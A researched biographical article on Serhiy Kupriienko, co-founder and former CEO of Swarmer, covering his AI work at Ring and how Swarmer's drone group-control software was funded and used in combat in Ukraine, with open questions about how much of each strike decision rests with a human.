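# Serhiy Kupriienko, Co-founder and Former CEO of the Drone-Swarm Company Swarmer

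## AI research at Ring and the turn to drones, 2007–2023

Serhiy Kupriienko is a Ukrainian computer scientist and a co-founder of Swarmer, a company whose software lets one person direct several drones at once. English-language sources also spell his name Serhii Kupriienko and Sergey Kuprienko. He spent about five years at the Ukrainian research centre of Ring, the American maker of video doorbells that Amazon bought in 2018. He then led Swarmer from January 2024 through its Nasdaq listing in March 2026. He resigned as global chief executive on 26 July 2026 but kept his seat on the board.

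The fullest official record of his career is the prospectus that Swarmer filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 15 June 2026. A company is legally liable for misstatements in such a filing, so it is more reliable than press profiles for dates and job titles. The sources for his reasons and ideas are mostly his own interviews, which he gave while he was raising money or looking for customers.

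### Pilots, operators and jamming

Small drones now do much of the killing along the front in Ukraine. In June 2025, on the aviation podcast The Vertical Space (*#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*), Kupriienko recalled that in 2022 the contested strip was perhaps five to ten kilometres deep, and that artillery and mortars covered most of it. By 2025 it reached 20 to 25 kilometres on each side, and drones covered it. Many of these are "first-person view" (FPV) drones, whose pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers by hand, often straight into the target. A Ukrainian army corps estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025) that it takes five FPV drones, at no more than $3,000 each, to knock out a tank that cost millions of dollars.

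People are harder to find. Kupriienko told DOU, a Ukrainian site for software developers, that a small drone needs at least one person and a large one two or three, according to dev.ua's *Co-founder of Ukrainian startup Swarmer*. On the podcast, he said a larger drone needs a crew of three to five. He estimated that a recruit with aptitude learns to fly an FPV drone in two to four weeks and may need another two to four to learn how to prepare and repair a particular model. Russian forces also hunt the best pilots and will fire their most expensive missiles at them, he said in July 2024 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 247*.

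Kupriienko's sales pitch, that an army with a million drones needs a million pilots, overstated the shortage. An FPV attack drone usually destroys itself on its only flight, so one pilot can use many of them, and the shortage limits how many a unit can fly at once. Kupriienko was selling a remedy for the shortage, as was the head of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian drone firm. Quoted by dev.ua in November 2025, the NORDA head also said that pilots were short and that his firm wanted one pilot to plan missions for 10 to 20 drones.

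Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives the radio and satellite signals drones depend on, makes the shortage worse. An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise, so the picture breaks up and the drone stops responding. Other jammers block GPS, so the drone and its crew lose track of where it is. Kupriienko told Rutt that by mid-2024 many sectors of the front effectively had no GPS. A unit could seat a navigator beside the pilot, which takes another person, or give the drone more computing power and a way to navigate without satellites. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* carried an estimate that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. Kupriienko gave Rutt a lower range of 15 to 30 percent, even for skilled, well-organised units, and neither figure came with data.

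Some FPV drones now avoid jamming in a simpler way, by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands. Kupriienko admits that he did not foresee this. Crews could keep their tactics and needed almost no retraining. But each cabled drone still needs its own pilot, so the argument for having one person control several drones rests more on the shortage of people than on jamming.

Kupriienko wanted to move from pilots to operators. Instead of steering a single drone by hand, an operator sets tasks for one or more drones, such as an area to search or a target to hit, and leaves the flying to software. Group control means that one operator directs several drones through one interface, whether or not the drones make decisions among themselves. Kupriienko keeps the word "swarm" for drones that do. Rutt compared the operator to a platoon leader who orders his sergeants to take a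 hill, and the pilot to the infantryman who does the marching and shooting, a comparison Kupriienko thought fair.

An army could then fly more drones with the people it has and keep more of those people away from the front. Manufacturers could also sell more drones. Kupriienko told DOU that a firm could not sell more than about 100 to a customer outside Ukraine, because no such customer had the staff to fly them. Group control still requires people on the ground to carry, prepare and check each drone. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*, Kupriienko said that this work, not the software, limited the number of drones.

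### From Chernihiv to Ring

According to the prospectus, Kupriienko received a master's degree in computer science in Chernihiv, in northern Ukraine, in 2007. Little is documented about the next eleven years. He told Rutt in 2024 that he had 15 years' experience with artificial intelligence. In 2025 he told The Vertical Space that he had worked for 15 years in computer vision, the branch of AI that identifies what is in an image. These statements suggest he started in the field in about 2009 or 2010.

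Rutt introduced him as a former head of research and development at FF Group. He gave no dates, and Kupriienko did not correct him. A trade directory entry, IFSEC Global's *FF Technologies s.r.o*, describes an FF Group that develops image-recognition algorithms and software for small devices with ARM processors, with its research department in the Czech Republic and its production in Ukraine. This may be the same company, but the entry names no staff, so the match is based only on the name and the line of work. If it is, Kupriienko had already worked, presumably before 2018, at a company that made recognition software for small, cheap computers. The Raspberry Pi 4, the hobbyist computer he later called Swarmer's workhorse, also has an ARM processor.

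Ring opened its Kyiv office in August 2016 with ten people to bring computer vision and machine learning into its products, 150sec reported. According to the Kyiv Post, they first worked on software that would let a doorbell distinguish between friends, neighbours and strangers. Amazon bought Ring in February 2018 for about $1 billion. By that summer the Kyiv centre had 500 staff and planned to double in size. It had also taken on work on mobile apps, device software and video stream quality.

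Kupriienko joined Ring in 2018, the year Amazon bought it. The prospectus lists four research posts of rising rank at Ring in Ukraine between then and January 2021, followed by the post of general manager of AI at a company called Squad Ukraine until January 2023. His employer had probably changed little more than its name. According to AIN.UA's *Ring Ukraine changes its name to Squad* (2021), the Ring office in Kyiv became Squad in January 2021, with more than 1,000 people still working on the same doorbells.

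It is less clear who employed those people. AIN.UA's reporters could find no legal entity for Ring in Ukraine. Individual contractors there signed with Deviget LLC, registered in Oregon, and Amazon's representatives said that Amazon had no company in Ukraine, only a contractor. A profile in The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, says Kupriienko worked for Amazon until the invasion of 2022. He did work on Amazon's products, but the profile is imprecise about his employer. It also suggests that he left when the invasion began, but according to the prospectus, he stayed at Squad until September 2023.

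The Kyiv centre had a troubled reputation in those years. In November 2019 five US senators wrote to Amazon about its access to customers' video, and Ring disclosed that it had dismissed four employees for opening more footage than their jobs required. The Intercept's *Ring Ukraine News Suppressed at Amazon’s Request, Journalists Say* recounts this without mentioning Kupriienko. It names Lyubomir Vasiliev as general manager of Ring Ukraine at the time. Kupriienko's later title covered only the centre's AI work.

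According to the prospectus, his teams built computer vision for more than 25 million devices. In such systems, people label recorded clips by hand, and a neural network learns from these examples to sort new footage. Ring's algorithms had to process millions of clips a day, so a mistake that happens once in a million clips would happen every day. Engineers who work at that scale spend much of their time on rare failures.

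That experience applies fairly well to drones. Kupriienko told Rutt that every AI system he had seen had many "corner cases", situations its designers did not foresee, and that Swarmer had borrowed from self-driving cars the practice of grading levels of autonomy and of risk. The trained models transfer poorly, because civilian systems learned from internet pictures, including pictures of cats, which are of little use for finding a camouflaged tank in a forest. Military developers also have to expect constant attempts to fool their systems, whereas a civilian developer may treat it as a curiosity that a printed sticker can defeat some face-recognition systems.

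Although Kupriienko specialised in computer vision, his company at first focused on software that lets drones work together, not on target recognition. The Air Current reported that Swarmer bought automatic terminal guidance, which steers a drone through its last stretch to the target, from outside suppliers. As late as October 2025, Kupriienko said that automatic target recognition was not yet in use. He seems to have brought from Ring mainly the experience of running AI on very large numbers of devices.

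His last post at Squad, from January to September 2023, was vice president for business continuity and protection, a role outside research. Business continuity means keeping an organisation working through disruption, which in Kyiv that winter included missile strikes and power cuts. Most accounts place the start of Swarmer in May 2023, so he spent about four months setting it up while still an executive at Squad.

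### The 2020 test and the "ethical Skynet"

The earliest date Kupriienko has given for his work on groups of drones is 2020. In the autumn of 2025, Euromaidan Press quoted him as saying, "We first tested the technology back in 2020," with work on a full product following in 2023. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Startup Swarmer Secures $15M in Record-Breaking Defense Tech Funding Round*, which draws on his interview with the business site Delo.ua, instead says that development began in 2020, with initial funding of $70,000. "Development" suggests a more continuous effort than a test.

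Neither article describes the test, so it may have involved flying drones or only a program running in a simulator. It is also unclear who "we" were. A photo caption in Euromaidan Press attributes the test to Swarmer, which did not exist until three years later. Kupriienko held a research post at Ring in 2020, but neither account connects the test to Ring.

Interviews from before the autumn of 2025 do not mention 2020. According to Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, apparently from 2024, the team first tested in a simulator it had written, then spent three weeks at a field base with drone pilots and the summer of 2023 on a test range, where it collected records of hundreds of flights. On the podcast in June 2025, Kupriienko began the story in May 2023. The 2020 date appeared only after Swarmer had raised $15 million, when a longer history could help the company. It may still be correct, since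 a small private experiment would leave little trace. An experiment before the war would also fit with Kupriienko's statement that the idea did not begin with defence alone. He said he had imagined household robots that would share the work of mowing and watering a lawn once the owner had told them what he wanted done. But the documented testing of Swarmer's technology starts in 2023.

The invasion of February 2022 gave the idea a military purpose. According to The Air Current, after Ukraine mobilised, Kupriienko and an unnamed colleague decided to work on a distributed operating system for robots, software that runs across many machines and lets them share work. He described it as "Skynet with ethical principles in place", a reference to the artificial intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

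Kupriienko told the story again to DOU in 2025, saying that he woke one morning, which he did not date, with the idea of "a normal, ethical Skynet". He said he wanted a system he could trust to protect people without having to wonder whether it would one day fall apart. In this account, he uses "ethical" mainly to mean dependable and gives no rule about whom a machine may attack. He also told The Air Current that people are afraid of AI, and that Swarmer had therefore built its system so that an operator understands what it is doing and what it will do next.

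A conversation in a restaurant in May 2023 led Kupriienko to the first combat use he could picture. He asked three or four professional drone pilots and two ground crew members to imagine flying a mission together, such as destroying a building with enemy soldiers inside. For 15 minutes they told him that they were aces and did not work together. He then asked them to imagine that they could stop the clock whenever they liked, get a coffee, and talk for as long as they needed.

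Over the next half hour, the pilots began to identify things they never had time to agree on in the air. For example, one pilot might ask another nearby to strike first with a charge that would break through the structure, then follow with his own. Kupriienko estimated that agreeing on this would take people ten minutes, so in practice they never did it. Flight data his team examined later did show pilots trying to work as a group, but never more than three at once.

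He said that a computer could reach the same agreement in 15 milliseconds and would take no longer with a larger group. The claim about larger groups is doubtful. Later in the same interview he said that the communication network, more than the mathematics, made large groups hard to manage, and radio links between drones can be jammed just as the link to a pilot can.

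## Founding Swarmer and entering Ukraine's defence sector, 2023–2024

According to the prospectus, Swarmer was formed on 15 May 2023, the same month Kupriienko questioned the pilots in the restaurant. He founded it with Alex Fink, whose background was in cameras and drones. Fink was chief executive until January 2024, although press accounts tend to call Kupriienko founder and chief executive as if he had run the company from the start. Kupriienko kept his post at Squad until September 2023, joined Swarmer's board that December and took over from Fink a month later.

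He was working on the product well before he had a title. He told Mind.ua that the team got sunburned four times during that summer's trials on the test range. By the time of that interview, apparently in the first half of 2024, Swarmer also had a chief product officer, Oleksandr Arapov, who explained what the first version of the software could do and what the team had removed from it.

### An American parent and engineers in Kyiv

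Swarmer put its parent company in the United States and its engineers in Kyiv. A US parent made it easier to raise money abroad, since American investors could use familiar contracts and did not have to buy into a Ukrainian company in wartime. Kupriienko expected most of his investors to come from the West. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that Ukraine's defence industry had many engineers and bright ideas but very few people who knew how to build a lasting business, and that it needed outside investors and advisers.

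The engineers had good reason to stay in Kyiv, close to the people who would use the software. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that most of his competitors had grown up in peacetime, and that his team learned more in two hours with pilots than a start-up in Santa Monica would in two years. This was a boast to investors, but the team had lived at a field base with pilots for three weeks. Kyiv was also under attack. Kupriienko told Rutt that air defences had shot down missiles near his home, and that each time he went back to the team and said they had to move faster.

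### The first money

The founders began with their own savings, which Euromaidan Press put at $70,000. Kupriienko said that $25,000 would have paid for "a week or two of work" in late summer 2023. At that rate, the savings would have lasted between three and six weeks. Either he exaggerated the company's costs or some of the team worked for little or nothing during the first summer.

In November 2023 D3, a venture fund and accelerator linked to former Google head Eric Schmidt, invested $125,000 in Swarmer. Fink was still chief executive at the time, and Kupriienko had not yet joined the board. The parties did not announce the amount, but AIN (2024), a Ukrainian technology news site, noted that $125,000 was D3's standard accelerator investment, and the prospectus confirms the figure.

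D3 invested through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). With a SAFE, the investor pays at once but receives shares only when the company next sells stock at an agreed price, usually on better terms than the new investors get. Unlike a loan, it has no interest or repayment date. This suited Swarmer, which was six months old, because nobody had to decide yet what the company was worth.

Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that D3, which invested in Swarmer, was the first serious fund to back Ukrainian defence technology, and that its people had been brave enough to fly in and take the train to Kyiv, which encouraged other investors. Some investors he approached told him they could not put money into a company whose product would eventually kill people, and some technology firms refused to share their software with him for the same reason.

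The founders told Mind.ua that several hundred thousand dollars had gone into the company and that at least three funds were involved. D3's $125,000 and the founders' $70,000 come to only $195,000. The rest may have come from investors the founders did not name, or they may have been counting money that funds had promised but not yet paid. At the time, they were preparing to raise millions of dollars in what Kupriienko called a standard Western seed round, a first large investment.

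They closed that round in August 2024, when RG.AI, Radius, Green Flag and D3 signed SAFEs with Swarmer. The company announced the deal on 16 September. Scroll.media's *Swarmer raises $15M* (2025) gave the total as $2.7 million and described RG.AI, which led the round, as an American defence-technology company. In Scroll.media's *Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company’s Co-Founder About It* (2025), the interviewer mentioned the September date and Kupriienko did not dispute it.

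Euromaidan Press instead reported a seed round of $2.9 million in 2023, but according to the filing, D3 first invested $125,000 in November 2023 and the larger round followed in August 2024. The mistaken figure may be a running total, since the reported $2.7 million, D3's first investment and a government grant of nearly $50,000 add up to about that amount.

### How a start-up reaches the front

In July 2024 a Reuters report in the Kyiv Post counted Swarmer among more than 200 technology firms. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that founders should find soldiers willing to try their product as quickly as possible. He said those who knew nobody in the military could go to hackathons, join the Army of Drones (a state programme that supplies drones and trains their crews), or write on Facebook to people who worked in the field. He added that many officials in the defence and digital ministries were keen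 to introduce developers to units. He would not say how Swarmer had reached the battlefield.

Military units often try equipment before the state approves it, which gives the developer a chance to fix problems. To approve a product, the Ministry of Defence "codifies" it by checking the documents and test results, assigning a stock number and clearing it for military use. State agencies can then buy it in quantity.

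Engineers also have to build the software into a drone by connecting it to the radio and to the autopilot, the electronics that keep the aircraft stable and on course. They then have to test the combination, and repeat the tests for each new model, because drones differ in speed, range and the load they carry.

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, aims to shorten this route by connecting developers with the armed forces, test sites and funding. Swarmer did not ask it for money at first because, Kupriienko said, the $25,000 grant then on offer was too small to be worth an application. A year later, in August 2024, Swarmer told AIN that it had received a larger grant from Brave1 of 2 million hryvnias, or nearly $50,000. By Kupriienko's estimate from the summer of 2023, that would have covered two to four weeks of work. Brave1 has since begun offering grants of up to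 €150,000 through a programme it runs with European Union support, according to *EU4UA Defence Tech*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service.

Brave1's introductions may have been worth more to Swarmer than the cash. Kupriienko told AIN that Brave1 provided testing facilities and put the company in touch with industry experts, investors, suppliers and possible partners. With its support, Swarmer also attended conferences in Warsaw and Krakow, a Danish-Ukrainian defence seminar and an event held by the Danish defence ministry's procurement organisation. This is the company's own account, given when it announced the grant, and Kupriienko named no test site or investor. The SAFEs date from the same month as the grant, but he did not say that Brave1 introduced the investors.

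Swarmer said it would spend the grant on making the system work with hundreds of drones at once. Soldiers were already using the first version of the software, so the grant cannot have paid for it.

### The first version in combat

Mind.ua reported that one unit of the Ukrainian armed forces was using Swarmer's recently released software, which the company then called Styx AI. The prospectus says that Swarmer's technology has been used in combat since 2023. These accounts could both be true if the first flights took place at the very end of that year and the unit began regular use early in 2024, but neither source gives an exact date or names the unit.

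The team spent a month and a half on the move from testing to combat and kept postponing it. Kupriienko said they wanted to be sure soldiers understood the system and it would work within the limits the military set. According to Arapov, the software could already perform complex operations with many drones, but the team deliberately "cut a lot of things" before handing it over. The version the unit received worked with only one type of drone and carried out simple operations within about an hour's flying distance.

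The team also added what Arapov called a big red button, which triggered several safeguards and brought the drone home. An operator who did not understand what the software was doing could use it to stop the mission without diagnosing the problem or losing the aircraft. Restricting the system to one type of drone also made the trial safer, because the team had fewer combinations of hardware and software to check and fewer possible causes to examine when something failed.

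The company still wanted to add more ambitious functions that would let drones pass targets to one another, strike them and confirm the result. It planned to finish a version with complex operations within six months. Two parts of the system remained incomplete. One would model the battlefield situation and predict what might happen next. The other would plan the group's behaviour, carry out the plan and revise it as new information came in.

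Kupriienko told Mind.ua that constant replanning separates a swarm from a simple group of drones. His team had yet to finish two components, including the one for planning, so by his definition the first version may not have controlled a swarm. The unit seems to have received something closer to group control. The article also gave the company's figure for how many drones the software could combine, 10 to 15, but not how many the unit flew together.

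Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that when the first pilots to use the software saw a drone fly by itself, they concluded that their commanders would no longer need them and would send them to the trenches. The red button could not address this worry. He told them that they would now command five, ten or fifty drones and do far more than before. He said they accepted this but were still afraid. Their fear was reasonable because Swarmer had no say in whether an army short of soldiers used the software to fly more drones with the same crews or the same number with fewer crews.

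Kupriienko said that newcomers needed ten minutes of training to get started, while professional pilots needed three hours because they kept asking what would happen if something failed. He later called these the most valuable questions. The ten minutes can only have covered the controls, not preparing the aircraft or judging when to use it, which remained separate skills.

### Selling software to drone makers

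Swarmer licensed its software to manufacturers and did not build its own drones. Kupriienko explained on The Jim Rutt Show that the company would concentrate on making drones work together, buy other components from suppliers and try to become "the best building brick" in a larger system. That system included the drones and the military networks that collect and analyse intelligence.

This plan suited the company's finances. A company that could spend $25,000 in a week or two could not afford to build a factory, and Ukraine already had plenty of drone makers. Kupriienko expected the country and its allies to send up to 1.5 million drones to the front in 2024. Even a successful new manufacturer would have supplied only a small share of these, while a software company could in principle supply software for any of them. The product also had to work across brands, because an army that buys from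 many makers gains little from group control if each operator can direct only one maker's drones.

The onboard computer was cheap enough for manufacturers to add. Swarmer mostly used the Raspberry Pi 4. In July 2024, Kupriienko said, without offering records to support it, that the company had sent several thousand of these boards to the front and seen only two fail.

Even so, the army had to accept a higher price for more capable drones. Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that the cheapest drones cost $300 to $400. He predicted that by spring 2025 drones equipped with AI would cost $2,000 to $5,000 and succeed 90 to 95 percent of the time. He put the hit rate of skilled units at 15 to 30 percent, so a unit flying $400 drones spends roughly $1,300 to $2,700 per hit. The AI drones would cost about $2,100 to $5,600 per hit. The army would often pay more for each target destroyed, but it would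 need little more than one flight per hit instead of three to seven, which matters most when pilots are scarce.

Kupriienko hoped that Swarmer's software would become a common standard, like DELTA, the Ukrainian military's online system for monitoring the battlefield. He said DELTA had taken eight years to develop and that everyone now used it. If Swarmer could achieve something similar in one year, he told Mind.ua, he would have reached his life's goal. In an interview for *Swarmer CEO Compares Drone Software Battle To Microsoft-Apple PC Wars* (Gill, 2026), Fink later compared the company to Microsoft, whose software runs on computers from many makers.

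It is less clear how much of the product came from other companies. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that Swarmer took "elements" from the American firms Palantir and Shield AI, added military software from the German arms maker Rheinmetall and included innovations from Avalor AI. He may have meant licensed products or only ideas. When Rutt asked how much Swarmer used from these four companies, Kupriienko said the company bought from various vendors but named none.

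Licensing also left Swarmer dependent on drone manufacturers, because it needed their cooperation to install its software and they could drop it or develop a rival. One early partner, a drone developer, gave Swarmer flight data to train its models. But each new partner required more engineering and testing, and the company later depended on a single customer. In October 2025, more than a year after the first unit received the software, Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that Swarmer was "only beginning to fully integrate systems with partners at scale".

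## The software in combat and his view of human control, from 2024

Kupriienko uses the word "swarm" more narrowly than most of his industry. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, he counts a group of drones as a swarm only if every drone knows everything about all the others, any of them can make decisions, and none of them leads. In dev.ua's *There is no single 'king' in architecture*, he said the system has no "king" who gives the orders. After the company's Nasdaq listing, he told DOU that if the enemy shoots down one drone before it hits the target, another takes over the task.

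Much of what people call swarming fails this test. In a drone light show, thousands of aircraft may fly at once, but each follows a route set in advance and none reacts to the others. On The Vertical Space, Kupriienko dismissed it as "micromanagement" to tell each drone what to do and how many minutes it has. He also excluded cases where one operator switches between drones, or where drones attack from several sides at once but only follow a script.

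Generals and executives at large arms firms kept asking Kupriienko what formations his drones flew in. He said birds stay close together because they signal by sight, but drones can exchange data by radio and don't need to. Their positions should depend on the enemy's defences and the terrain. He eventually told his engineers to add some formations so that he could stop explaining this.

His definition sets no minimum size and does not rule out human approval, but others define a swarm more narrowly. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who headed electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told the defence publisher Janes that swarming meant AI coordinating several drones to strike a target without an operator's involvement. Military experts cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* reserve "full-scale swarm" for hundreds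 of drones. Kupriienko would therefore count three drones that divide up an attack after a person has approved it as a swarm, while Pavlenko and these experts would not, which partly explains the later disagreement over whether Ukraine uses swarms at all.

### Dividing a task without a leader

On The Jim Rutt Show, Kupriienko gave the example of jamming that cuts communication between two drones assigned to hit a tank. Each drone estimates its own chance of success from its battery, its distance from the tank and the bomb it carries, then does the same for the other drone using the last data it received. If the first drone estimates its own chance at 0.75 and the other's at 0.95, it does not attack. The second drone makes the same calculation and attacks. Once they have left the jammed area, they exchange data again.

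The method depends on the old data still being roughly right. Suppose the second drone loses much of its battery power after contact breaks and recalculates its own chance as 0.5. It leaves the tank to the first drone, but the first still uses the old figure of 0.95 for the second and leaves the tank to it. Neither attacks until they regain contact. Larger groups have more such gaps, so radio links are very important even for drones that can operate without them for a while. In April 2026 Swarmer announced a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios, to integrate HIMERA's radios into the next version of Swarmer's software, Kryzhanivska reported.

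### A mission with three drones

The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a mission, and a reader posted a long extract on Slashdot. A senior Ukrainian officer described a common attack on a Russian trench, using one reconnaissance drone and two carrying small bombs. The operator gave the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spotted the enemy position. The reconnaissance drone mapped a route for the bombers, and the drones decided among themselves which would drop its bombs and when.

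*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a commentary from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a planner and a navigator working with the operator, who orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. The operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, to give the enemy fewer signals to jam or trace. The software chooses when each bomber attacks based on its distance to the target and its remaining battery power and bombs. Each bomber may carry up to 25 bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

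On The Vertical Space, Kupriienko described a larger version of this mission, which he calls "seek and hit". The operator sends 10 or 15 drones to an area and marks places they must avoid, including those near friendly air defences, which tend to shoot at anything that flies. A person watching the video then marks a vehicle or a group of soldiers, but does not choose which drone attacks. A drone with a bomb meant for infantry will attack the soldiers, and the operator sees only that the drones have, for example, three shots left in total. Navigation without GPS may leave the drones some 300 metres from where they should be, so the engineers had to design the targeting stage to allow for that error.

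In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Kupriienko said that the software had cut the people needed for a mission from nine to three. With the usual group of three drones, that is still one person per drone, so the saving is smaller than "one operator, many drones" suggests. The figure of nine is presumably for larger drones, which he said need at least three people each. The ratio would improve with bigger groups if three people could still manage them, though ground crews would have more aircraft to prepare.

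### A model inside fixed rules

Swarmer's prospectus describes a design rule under which AI modules choose only among options that rule-based software has already fixed. Engineers write rule-based software line by line and can predict what it will do in a given situation, but a trained model learns from examples, and even its makers may not be able to explain a particular choice. Under this rule, the rule-based software might first exclude every drone that has the wrong bomb or would have to cross a forbidden area, and the model would then pick from the rest.

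Kupriienko had described much the same arrangement to Rutt in 2024 and compared the rules to a cage around the model's decisions. The company accepted less efficient choices to keep the system understandable to operators. It also kept to set patterns of operation, because neighbouring units have to know what to expect from the drones. He thought putting a system like ChatGPT in charge on the battlefield would be a very bad idea, at least for now. He expected to reconsider the balance between efficiency and clarity in a year or two.

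The cage keeps the model from doing something nobody planned for, but the software can still make a mistake within the rules, such as striking a civilian lorry it has taken for a military one in an area where attacks are allowed. When the Ukrainian business outlet NV asked whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of bad decisions, Kupriienko agreed that mistakes were possible and could cost lives. In remarks Kryzhanivska quoted, he said that in testing his team aims to reduce errors and to trace each one to its cause so that it does not happen again in combat.

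### What the mission count measures

Swarmer's main evidence that its software works is the number of combat missions that have used it. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* gave an early, undated figure of more than 10,000. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that the number was more than 70,000, and Euromaidan Press reported over 82,000 that October. By February 2026 the company was claiming more than 100,000.

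The prospectus defines a combat mission as one flown by a drone carrying Swarmer OS, the company's onboard software, at any degree of autonomy. The mission totals would therefore include flights by single drones with a person making most of the decisions, not only coordinated swarm attacks.

The officer who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said his unit had used the technology more than a hundred times. At that rate, it would take about 700 units to reach 70,000 missions, or more than 200 if each drone in a group of three counted as a separate mission. He said other units also had drones with the software, and some may have flown them far more often than his did. But it is more likely that most of the 70,000 were simpler flights.

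The count grew by about 4,500 a month between October 2025 and February 2026, but in August SecurityWorldMarket's *Technological partnership advances US drone swarm capabilities* (2026) still gave it as more than 100,000. At the earlier pace, it would have passed 120,000 by then. The company may have kept using a round number in its announcements, or the army may have been flying fewer missions with the software.

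Swarmer has also given more than one starting date. It dates combat use from 2023 in its prospectus but counts missions from April 2024 in its releases. Fink, then the company's US chief executive, told the news agency AFP that Swarmer had been deploying "early swarm technology" in combat since April 2024, according to Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* The officer's account suggests that his kind of mission began later still. He said Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines, around September 2024, and afterwards to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

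### How large the groups are

Reported group sizes vary because some describe actual use, some describe tests, and one is a software limit. The officer usually flew three drones and knew of others who had flown up to eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested the software with up to 25, and by the time of *Drone Swarms Go to War* it was preparing a test with 100. The highest figure, 690, is a mathematical limit in the software. Kupriienko told The Vertical Space that his team would deal with that limit when they reached it.

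When Scroll.media asked in September 2025 how many drones the system could combine, he said he could not answer without the approval of the General Staff, the armed forces' high command. He said only that it was "more than anyone might expect" and referred the interviewer to The Wall Street Journal. A month later he told Euromaidan Press that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers were lower in practice. As of spring 2026, the company had spent six or seven months adapting its software to small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs, according to Kryzhanivska. Eight drones is still the largest group that anyone outside the company has described being used in combat.

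### Whether Ukraine uses swarms yet

Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the attacks its reporters described were the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Three months earlier, Kupriienko was asked on The Vertical Space whether any coordination of the kind he had defined was happening in Ukraine. He replied that he had not seen any, apart from what some intelligence agency might be doing. He may have meant that no competitor had managed it, since he then described Swarmer's own demonstration in North America. But the newspaper reported in September that Ukraine had carried out swarm attacks for much of the past year, which would include the month he gave that answer.

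Ukrainian officials were also still cautious in 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AFP in May that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, said that such projects existed but were not large-scale, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. An officer from the 412th brigade said the military had long been waiting for swarms. Malay Mail, which carried the AFP report, also quoted Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who called swarms "totally overhyped". He had a commercial reason to think so, because he runs the Fourth Law, a company that sells other kinds of drone autonomy.

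The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is a more independent source. Its *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* reports that forces have demonstrated swarms to some extent in live-fire trials but have not used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. This is compatible with the officer's account if only a few units were flying groups of three, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Swarmer's 100,000 missions were swarm missions.

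In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reported that the ministry was working with Brave1, the state defence-technology cluster, to expand a simpler form of group control for cargo flights. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click in a single interface and steers by hand only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month, though the ministry did not give the number or rule out other causes.

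The ministry did not name the software's supplier, so there is no basis for crediting Swarmer with it. The system also would not count as a swarm under Kupriienko's definition, because the drones do not divide the work among themselves. He told DOU that Swarmer also had a mode for running several drones from one station, and called it one of the most basic. The ministry was still trying to spread this kind of control in late 2026, which suggests that most units did not yet have even this basic capability.

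### Who decides to strike

Kupriienko has said since 2024, with little change, that the software may cancel an attack or give it to a different drone, but that a person must approve any attack. In October 2025 he told Euromaidan Press that the system could also change the target, but that "the final decision to strike remains with the person". He compared this to an ordinary army, in which commanders give permission to destroy a specific target.

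His descriptions of a "kill box" are harder to reconcile with that rule. The term, which he takes from NATO, means an area in which an officer has authorised attacks in advance. On The Vertical Space, he imagined a square 500 metres on a side and 35 kilometres away. The officer takes responsibility for there being no civilians or friendly troops inside. Five drones with ten bombs then go there, find every vehicle not yet destroyed and attack, "completely autonomous". A person has approved the place and the type of target, but the drones pick out the individual vehicles. For missions 10 to 15 kilometres away, where the risk of hitting friendly troops is higher, he preferred to have a person mark the targets.

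The Air Current likewise described the kill box as one of the ways an operator might use Swarmer's technology. Soldiers were probably not using it fully by October 2025, when Kupriienko said that automatic target recognition was not yet in use. The kill box requires the company's systems to make at least part of the decision about what is a valid target. Fink took a stricter position in Malay Mail in May 2026, saying that nobody could yet trust the technology to make that decision and that the company did not want its systems to make it. In the two modes he described, either the drones fly to an area and human pilots take over to attack, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes.

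Press accounts of the missions already flown differ on how much control people had over the attacks. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, described attacks without direct operator control, while The Decoder reported that a person authorises each attack once the drones have identified a target. The officer's phrase, a command to engage when the drones spot the position, could mean that the operator gives the order at that moment or before the drones arrive.

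The difference matters because even a person who approves a particular target leaves machines to decide when to attack and which drone does it. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says that Swarmer's drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. People still make the firing decisions, it says, but the pressures of war will probably push such systems towards more autonomy. The timing seems more worrying than the choice of attacker, provided that every drone carries a weapon suited to the target. In the minutes between approval and attack, soldiers may try to surrender or a civilian may walk into the trench, and the person who gave the approval may not be watching.

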